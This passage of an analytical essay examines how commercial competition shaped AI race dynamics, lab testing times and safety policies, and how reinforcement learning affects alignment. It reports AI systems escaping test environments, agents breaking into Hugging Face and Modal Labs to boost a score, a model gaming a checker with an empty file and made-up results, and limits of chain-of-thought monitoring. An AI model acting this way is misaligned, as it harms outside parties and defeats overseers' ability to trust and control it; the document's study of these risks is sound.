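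*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, extra firms push the whole industry towards speed. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also lower the risk, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. If this is right, the boom's new money could have made a small race safer, and the new companies the boom attracted did more of the harm than the money did.

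The same model could explain why executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. In the model, firms with enough competitors keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

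Later work has also weakened the finding that knowledge of capabilities is dangerous. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck, so that the chance of winning rises smoothly with a team's lead. Public knowledge of capabilities then leads rivals to compete less if they discover they are far apart, and to cut more corners if they discover they are close. The first effect is larger unless small leads nearly always decide the race, so a race is usually safer when all teams can see each other's progress than when each knows only its own.

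*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can watch each other over time and choose to stop. Each further step raises a firm's profits but adds to the chance of a disaster that would end everyone's profits. With invented numbers, a step that adds 3% to profits and 1% to the chance of disaster is worth taking, but one that adds 1% to profits and 2% to the chance of disaster is not, even if the rival takes no further steps. Once the firms reach that point, either can stop safely, because the other will see it and prefer to stop too. If firms learn of each other's moves too slowly, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain in the model.

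Labs can hide progress by keeping their strongest models internal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that this makes mutual restraint harder, because a lab that breaks an understanding can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and labs slow to the pace set by the common rule. Commercial success discourages this openness, because a discovery that could win customers is worth keeping secret.

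A single cautious company achieves far less than a common rule would, and models differ on how its rivals would respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way, and may even speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what every lab gets by surviving.

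### Who joined, and what they wanted

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were the main competitors before ChatGPT. Microsoft was the first big company to respond to ChatGPT's success. On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after the launch, it showed a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology built in. According to Bass (2023), Microsoft aimed to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that search was the largest category of software, and said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023).

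Bing took much less of Google's business than Nadella had suggested it might. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reports that he later attributed his challenge to "exuberance". But even an unsuccessful threat can change a company's behaviour. On 20 April 2023 Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind, which Alba and Love (2023) called its latest move to keep from falling behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis's message to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023) came with a promise to develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly".

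Armstrong and colleagues had recommended mergers as the best way to reduce the number of teams. Google merged two labs into one, but it did so to move faster. The merger also tied DeepMind, which had been known mainly for research, more closely to a company defending its main source of income, and a count of teams doesn't capture that change.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes competitors less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less. These patterns fit Google's position in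 early 2023, but they come from exploratory analyses of people playing a game, so they only suggest how a company with a board and lawyers might behave.

ChatGPT's influence on the other Western entrants is harder to establish. Meta was working on the technology before the boom, and had shared a language model as large as GPT-3 with researchers in May 2022. The French start-up Mistral AI began in spring 2023, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced xAI that July. ChatGPT's success must have made it easier for new companies to raise money, but the dates alone don't prove that their founders would have done something else without it.

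By September 2026 the American government treated Meta and xAI as peers of the older labs. Both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It carries no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

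The evidence of a direct response to ChatGPT is clearer for Chinese companies. They had invested heavily in AI for a decade, but ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised them (Gordon, 2023, *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*). OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Beijing reportedly shut down local developers' workarounds, which left a large market without a leading product. The search company Baidu unveiled its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023.

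Baidu's motive was largely domestic. It had long hoped that AI would help it regain ground from Tencent and Alibaba. Both rivals also released AI products. In May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called AI an opportunity comparable to the internet and smartphones. Much like Microsoft, Baidu was using a new technology to challenge companies that had beaten it with an older one.

### The contest between the United States and China

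Governments were competing over AI well before ChatGPT. China made AI a national priority in 2017 and put tens of billions of dollars into it. In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China and delay the growth of a Chinese industry that could make them. Ord calls this a major sign of serious intent. ChatGPT came out the following month, so it can't have caused either decision.

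ChatGPT changed what the American and Chinese governments were competing over. China had matched or overtaken the United States in the number of AI papers published, and some experts thought its huge supply of personal data gave it a natural advantage. ChatGPT showed that American companies were ahead in the kind of AI that had suddenly become most important, which depended on advanced chips. The US government then saw more value in its existing export controls on those chips, and tightened them in October 2023.

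Censorship slowed China's chatbot developers even as they faced pressure to compete. China's regulator proposed strict rules for chatbots and then, in July 2023, issued a weaker version that promised to support innovation but still required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Gordon quotes an analyst, Paul Triolo, who thought the government was undecided and that its vague rules would make Chinese companies more cautious.

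In the United States, competition with China became an argument against slowing AI development. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the investor Marc Andreessen lobbied against AI regulation, arguing that it would hold back American innovation. They also said that a proposed pause in developing advanced AI would help China catch up. Company and state rivalry reinforce each other, because a company that wants to move fast for commercial reasons can present its speed as serving the national interest, and a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to accept this.

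The argument assumes that racing is the best choice whatever China does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. A country that is behind also doesn't have to behave recklessly. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if two states are only moderately hostile, the weaker one holds back from using a risky technology until it has caught up.

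Commercial demand may also make a future agreement between the two countries harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up rather than six, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it gradually runs out of things to copy. This delay gives the leader time to respond if the follower secretly breaks a joint pause.

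But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so after two years a secret effort would reach the leader's level in under six months. Each side would therefore need to watch the other more closely, at growing expense. In Gan's example, a joint pause remains worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible.

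These numbers are based on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months. Sales of chatbots and coding agents are one of the main reasons it grows so quickly, and customers would presumably go on using existing models during a pause. Commercial success could therefore shorten the time for which a pause is workable, even if companies stopped training new models. This is also a reason for governments to count and inspect data centres before they agree to anything. In 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow down.

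### How close the competitors are, and how many can afford to stay

The leading AI developers are not far ahead of their competitors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compared the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the first five months of 2026, the open models were about four months behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, and about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap also shows roughly how far China is behind.

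A four-month lead gives a company little time for extra safety work. If a lab delayed a model by that long while its rivals kept going, an open-weight competitor could match it, and other closed labs might do so sooner. However, released models are an imperfect measure of a lab's lead, because labs have stronger models that the public can't use. A lab may be much further ahead than it appears, or its rivals may have unreleased models that are just as good.

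The cost of computing power, however, keeps the group at the very front small, and in both Gan's model and the older one, having fewer competitors lowers the risk. High costs do less to stop companies from following closely, because followers can learn from what the leaders have already shown to work.

Chatbot sales also affect which companies can afford AI research. Google and Meta can fund it from advertising. Without customers, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have had to shrink or sell themselves to a larger company, leaving the race to technology giants. Having fewer competitors might have made the race safer, but not if Ord is right that these companies understand the danger less well than the labs do.

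## What competition has done to testing, release and safety commitments

Formal models of a race predict that developers will give up some safety to stay ahead of their rivals. The evidence that real companies have done so comes from a few decisions about when to release an AI model, how long to test it and what to promise beforehand. Rivalry played some part in most of these decisions, but the companies usually had other reasons too.

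### Holding back Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic used the model for safety research and did not offer it to customers until March 2023, when the public could already use similar chatbots.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from Georgetown University's CSET, treats Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. Any company can claim to care about safety, so the claim is more believable when it comes with an action that an insincere company would find too costly. Some signals cost money at the start, while others put a company's reputation at risk if it breaks a promise. The delay had what CSET calls an installment cost, which is paid later, in this case through lost sales.

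The study contrasted this restraint with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused elsewhere, including faster safety reviews at Google. Helen Toner co-wrote it in her role at CSET, while she was also on OpenAI's board.

Delaying Claude's release seems to have hurt Anthropic commercially. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Dario Amodei blames the delay for Anthropic losing the lead in consumer AI. But Anthropic was a small research company in 2022 and might have struggled to serve millions of users even if it had launched first.

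Some people doubt that the delay slowed the race, because OpenAI employees had apparently heard what Claude could do. One LessWrong commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. John Schulman's team had a separate reason to build a chatbot, which was that users kept asking follow-up questions, but hearing about Claude could still have affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

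Even if a rumour about Claude hurried one competitor, Anthropic's delay in releasing the model probably made some difference, because a public launch would have alerted investors, newspapers and every other technology company. The benefit lasted only until OpenAI launched its own chatbot, so the delay gave the world a few extra months at most.

### Faster reviews at Google and Meta

Google and Meta had chatbots before ChatGPT and were careful with them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), Meta released Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, and the chatbot changed the subject if a user mentioned religion. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said it was boring "because it was made safe". Google let a limited number of people try a restricted version of its LaMDA model.

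Within two months of ChatGPT's launch, Meta employees were circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster, and Google had declared a "code red". *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI* quotes a New York Times report on an internal Google presentation, which described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". Google would press the employees who checked whether AI was fair and ethical to approve products faster, let development teams carry out some reviews themselves, and "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

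This is some of the best evidence that ChatGPT made a competitor less careful. Google made the change within weeks of the launch, and the presentation described a higher tolerance for risk as well as a more efficient process.

It is less clear how much safety Google gave up. Google employees told the Washington Post that the company kept its most advanced technology out of its products because it feared bad publicity. A chatbot that gives a single answer also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, thought Google had been slow mainly because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT created such a reason by threatening Google's search business. Gebru added that people who warned about harms had never had much power at the company.

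Even without ChatGPT, Google might also have released more of its work. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022.

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, an unnamed former employee claimed that internal reviewers had judged Bard unsafe, and that a manager edited their responses before passing them to Google's leaders. If true, this would be much worse than a faster review, but the claim depends on one anonymous source.

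### Bing's early version of GPT-4

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 to challenge Google. Within days, people testing it published conversations in which it threatened them or said it loved them. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges because long ones seemed to confuse the model.

Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, which means Microsoft gave the public a version of the model about five weeks before OpenAI was ready to release it. A lab's caution achieves less if its commercial partner has the same model and is in more of a hurry to release it.

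The link to competition is unusually clear here, but haste doesn't fully explain Bing's behaviour. As Christiano suspected, Microsoft may have trained it badly. Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Tay, also failed in 2016, long before there was a race to sell chatbots. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day, after users got it to repeat racist abuse. Bing's testers may also have missed problems that appeared only in long conversations. Some developers, including OpenAI, believed that releasing a model to the public was the only way to find out what harm it could do. There is some support for this view in how quickly users found Bing's faults and in Microsoft's reducing them within days. Public release is much harder to defend for a model whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

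### Less time for testing

*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* considers what OpenAI would cut if Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, led it to release its next model three months early. OpenAI would have to save the time on pretraining, later training, safety tests or work with test users. It would need a model better than Claude 3, so it would be unlikely to cut the training, which leaves the safety tests and the product work. Skipping some tests may do little harm if the model isn't very dangerous, but the lab may get used to shorter tests and keep using them for very dangerous ones.

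In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

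OpenAI gave a technical explanation for its faster testing. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had therefore built automated tests that could keep up. It says that experts also continued to examine models in depth. If a model differs only slightly from one already tested thoroughly, a week of testing may be enough. But a news report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), describes the automation as a way to speed up product development, so efficiency and commercial pressure may both have contributed.

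The number of days a company spends testing a model is a poor measure of how careful it is. A lab can use automated tests to ask a model thousands of questions in an hour, more than a team of people could ask in a month. But these tests mostly cover problems that someone has already thought of. A person who spends two months with a model can find a danger that nobody had written a test for, and a lab that shortens its testing probably loses such discoveries first.

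The same update removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tests for under the framework. Fortune (2025) noted that testing whether a model could spread disinformation had previously been mandatory. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning. The company had limited the framework to severe harms that are sudden or irreversible. No public evidence ties this change to a competitor.

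### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI also said in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

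Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, had included an escape clause since 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how it changed.

| Policy | What competitors' behaviour would change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
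| Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic adopts its strongest safeguards only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |

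The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already use a competitor's unguarded model to help make a weapon, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents little harm. The main effect of strict safeguards is then that OpenAI loses customers.

Every developer can reason this way. One careless company gives a second company grounds to relax its safeguards, and the two together give a third grounds to do the same. Each step may add so little to the overall risk that it passes OpenAI's test, even if the steps together add a lot. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor limits how far its own standards can fall, but that limit drops if the competitor's standards do. The clauses that permit weaker safeguards show that both companies expected competitive pressure on them, but they don't prove that either company has weakened its safeguards.

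### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some early backers of Anthropic, including Dustin Moskovitz, understood from Amodei that the company would not release models more capable than its competitors' best. Anthropic ended that restraint in March 2024 when it released Claude 3 Opus. Some employees have since said that the restraint was a strategy at the time and never a commitment.

Anthropic has also changed its written commitments, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes since 2023. In October 2024 the company began requiring full tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025, shortly before it first used its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it decided that these did not have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. It argued that the main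 danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards fell short. The new version kept the existing protections and turned many stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

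Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. It argues in the policy that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

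Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was mainly a response to design flaws, and that he had been pushing for it for about a year. One flaw was that tests could not clearly show when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused in this situation would seem to be raising a false alarm.

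Another flaw was that the next level of safeguards seemed out of reach. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report which found that the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably need government help. Williams and Freund add that the company had an incentive not to admit reaching a danger threshold, because reaching one would require such demanding safeguards.

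Competition still has a role in Karnofsky's explanation. He concedes that slowing down might be a good idea if the other developers could be relied on to do the same. Without competitors, Anthropic could have taken more time when tests were uncertain and security requirements were hard to meet. Competition made delay look pointless or harmful, even if no particular competitor prompted the rewrite.

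Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but a spokeswoman said the change was unrelated, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute is more cynical in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks Anthropic's policies had always neglected the ordinary harms of current chatbots, and that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

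Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think the loss is smaller than it looks. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, they would rather the company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break.

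The new policy does commit Anthropic to delay in some cases. If it develops a model that could automate the work of top research teams and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Labs keep their best models and much of their safety work secret, so these commitments may rarely take effect.

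### Models held back and training paused

On 7 April 2026, less than two months after dropping its promise, Anthropic announced that it would not release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. During tests, the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software, some of them decades old. An early version had also got out of a restricted test environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher supervising it. Anthropic gave about 50 vetted partners access to the model so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks.

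On 9 June, nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous. Perhaps the blocks removed most of the danger, or perhaps Anthropic wanted to sell the model before its competitors caught up. Holding back Mythos had also brought Anthropic a lot of attention as the company with the most powerful model.

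Still, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of a product that no competitor could match. That is good evidence that a lab can put safety ahead of revenue for a while. But this is easiest with a clear lead, and Fable topped every major benchmark when it came out. The case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if a competitor were about to release an equally strong model.

OpenAI has also paused some of its training after an accident. In July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and broken into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of RL training intended for products and put its largest planned RL run on hold. It also tightened its monitoring and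 began rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking abilities had worried it, sixteen days after announcing these changes.

Competition may have improved one kind of safety practice, the publication of safety frameworks and reports. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since done the same. Labs also publish safety reports when they release models, and Anthropic's new policy requires a report on its overall risks every three to six months.

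California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks from frontier developers, which gives companies a legal reason to publish some safety information. OpenAI has written a separate framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. Governments are also becoming more involved in testing. CSET's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026) describes agreements that allow American officials to examine models for security risks before launch. These reports and tests make dangers harder to hide, but they don't give companies more time to fix them. Companies also still write most of the reports about themselves.

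### Calls to slow down, and the antitrust problem

In early June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international system that could slow AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to the signatories, "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI had helped word the petition, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for a slowdown with the White House.

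By September some of the people building the models were blunter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

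Coxon's resignation was what CSET calls a costly signal, because he gave up his job. An executive who calls for a slowdown gives up much less, especially when the government is unlikely to agree to one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A lab that wanted rules for everyone would have reason to support such audits, although it might sincerely object to a bill's details.

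The labs can't easily arrange a slowdown among themselves. American antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they sell, so a private agreement to delay models could look like a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. Each lab is free to delay a model on its own, and all of them could obey a government order to delay. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, asked policymakers in May to clarify when AI companies may coordinate and share information about safety.

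On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption to let labs hold safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help.

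The suit may well fail, since stating similar opinions in public is very different from agreeing to act on them. It could still make cooperation harder, because company lawyers now have a reason to discourage executives from discussing release dates with competitors. A lab that would rather not slow down can also use the law as a respectable excuse.

### Doubts about the strongest internal models

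In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some models had been difficult or even impossible to control during internal tests. Staff were considering whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited number of customers, or stop training stronger models.

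The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But several had made similar criticisms under their own names two months earlier. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but as Anthropic pointed out, it does not make the model safe. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased. An internal model can also speed up a lab's research, so a company that gives up sales of its best model may still use it to get ahead of its competitors. If labs compete more through research than through products, the number of models they withhold will become a worse measure of their caution.

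### What a fair comparison would need

Every frontier lab has competitors, so nobody can compare a lab in a race with one that has no rivals. The years before ChatGPT aren't a clean comparison either. OpenAI and DeepMind were already competing, and their models were much less dangerous, so shorter testing may have been reasonable.

A better approach would be to compare the same lab's decisions under more and less competitive pressure. For each model, researchers would need the planned and actual release dates, the amount of testing planned and completed, the faults testers found and those that appeared only after release. They could then check whether labs cut their planned tests more often in the weeks after a competitor's launch. A lab doesn't choose when its competitors launch, so those dates help separate the effect of rivalry from the lab's own preferences. The comparison would have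 to allow for improvements in automated testing and for differences in how dangerous the models were.

Outsiders have almost none of this information. They hear about a rushed test if an employee talks to a newspaper, and about a delay if the company publicizes it. They don't hear about unannounced extra testing or skipped tests that cause no harm. Anthropic plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Such reviews would be much more useful if they included planned and actual testing times, and if other labs published the same figures.

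Researchers could also compare companies that depend on chatbot sales with those that don't. Google can pay for AI research from advertising, but this did not protect it from pressure to hurry. It sped up its reviews in 2023 because ChatGPT threatened the search business that its advertising depends on.

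## How commercial demand is changing the training that made models easier to align

Competition affects how labs train their models as well as how long they test them. The claim that language models were good luck for alignment depends on the models learning mostly by imitation. But customers increasingly pay for agents that finish long jobs, and labs train these agents largely with reinforcement learning (RL), as they did the earlier game-playing systems. If RL removes the benefits of imitation, chatbots' success will have made models harder to align, as well as leaving researchers less time to align them.

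### Four advantages of learning from human text

The best-known advantage is that language models learn human values. People's judgements affect what they write, so a model has to learn something about those judgements to predict the next word well. Developers can use concepts the model already has instead of teaching them from scratch.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that pretraining text about AI systems affects how models behave. Training on extra text that showed AI systems behaving well made models less misaligned, while text that showed them behaving badly made models more so. Part of the benefit lasted through later training. Models trained on the good examples throughout pretraining ended with a misalignment rate of 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for models given them only in the last 1% of pretraining, so developers can get most of the effect by adding the examples only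 at the end.

But later training can undo this. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that such reading helped when the final training fully specified what the developers wanted, but did not reliably make up for even small mistakes in that training. Such mistakes are most likely in RL on complicated tasks, because it is hard to write a reward that captures everything the developers meant.

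Language models also have no built-in goal. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* explains why this should help with alignment. A pure text predictor is trained only to produce a good next word. Its training doesn't reward planning ahead, so it has no reason to deceive people strategically, and learning to copy human writing puts little pressure on it to exceed human ability. RL rewards the final result, so it also rewards planning and any other ability that helps achieve that result, even beyond human level.

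The best test of this compares two models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that share the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to RL. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave both models office-like tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as searching a long log. V3 took a shortcut 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero. In one task, R1-Zero had to build and test a small statistical model. It read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with made-up results. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so RL may not explain the whole gap.

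But imitation doesn't guarantee good goals. A model that learns to imitate people also learns to imitate those with bad goals, and the models in *Alignment Pretraining* behaved worse after training on text about misbehaving AI, even without RL.

The third advantage is readable reasoning. Current models solve hard problems by first writing out their reasoning in a "chain of thought". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text can be revealing. The network can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a word. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. Because the model learned from human writing, it tends to use words with their ordinary meanings. Another program can therefore read the reasoning and look for signs of bad intent.

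Reading a model's reasoning often reveals when it is exploiting flaws in its rewards. Models doing this have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and 72% of the shortcuts that Thaman found came with an explicit justification. But Korbak and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring could stop working. In RLHF, nearly all the pressure on the model comes from text that people wrote or judged, whereas RL on outcomes rewards any reasoning that leads to the right answer, even if people can't follow it.

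The last advantage is that language models became useful before they became dangerous, which gave researchers years to study real systems that could do little harm. Most of the experiments described here would have been impossible without those systems. But this period may be ending. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that AI systems probably could not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, even without safeguards. A year later, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into at least two companies.

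### The growth of RL

Until about September 2024, developers usually used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then researchers found ways to train reasoning models that made extra reinforcement learning worthwhile. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterwards. With the new methods, developers could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million afterwards.

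Epoch AI cites an estimate that computation for this later training could grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight, or around May 2025. In September 2025 Epoch AI still expected labs to reach that point "soon", so either growth was somewhat slower or the starting share was below 1%. Growth could not continue at that rate for long, because RL was about to become a large part of total training costs.

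Labs have gained a great deal from reinforcement learning (RL). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the difference came from RL. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes labs as "laser focused" on expanding RL. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and Anthropic attributes this to better algorithms and RL (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

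RL may also explain some of the recent acceleration at Anthropic that METR attributed mainly to AI doing research. Late in 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. It raises the possibility that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale RL a year later, in which case METR gave too much credit to automated research.

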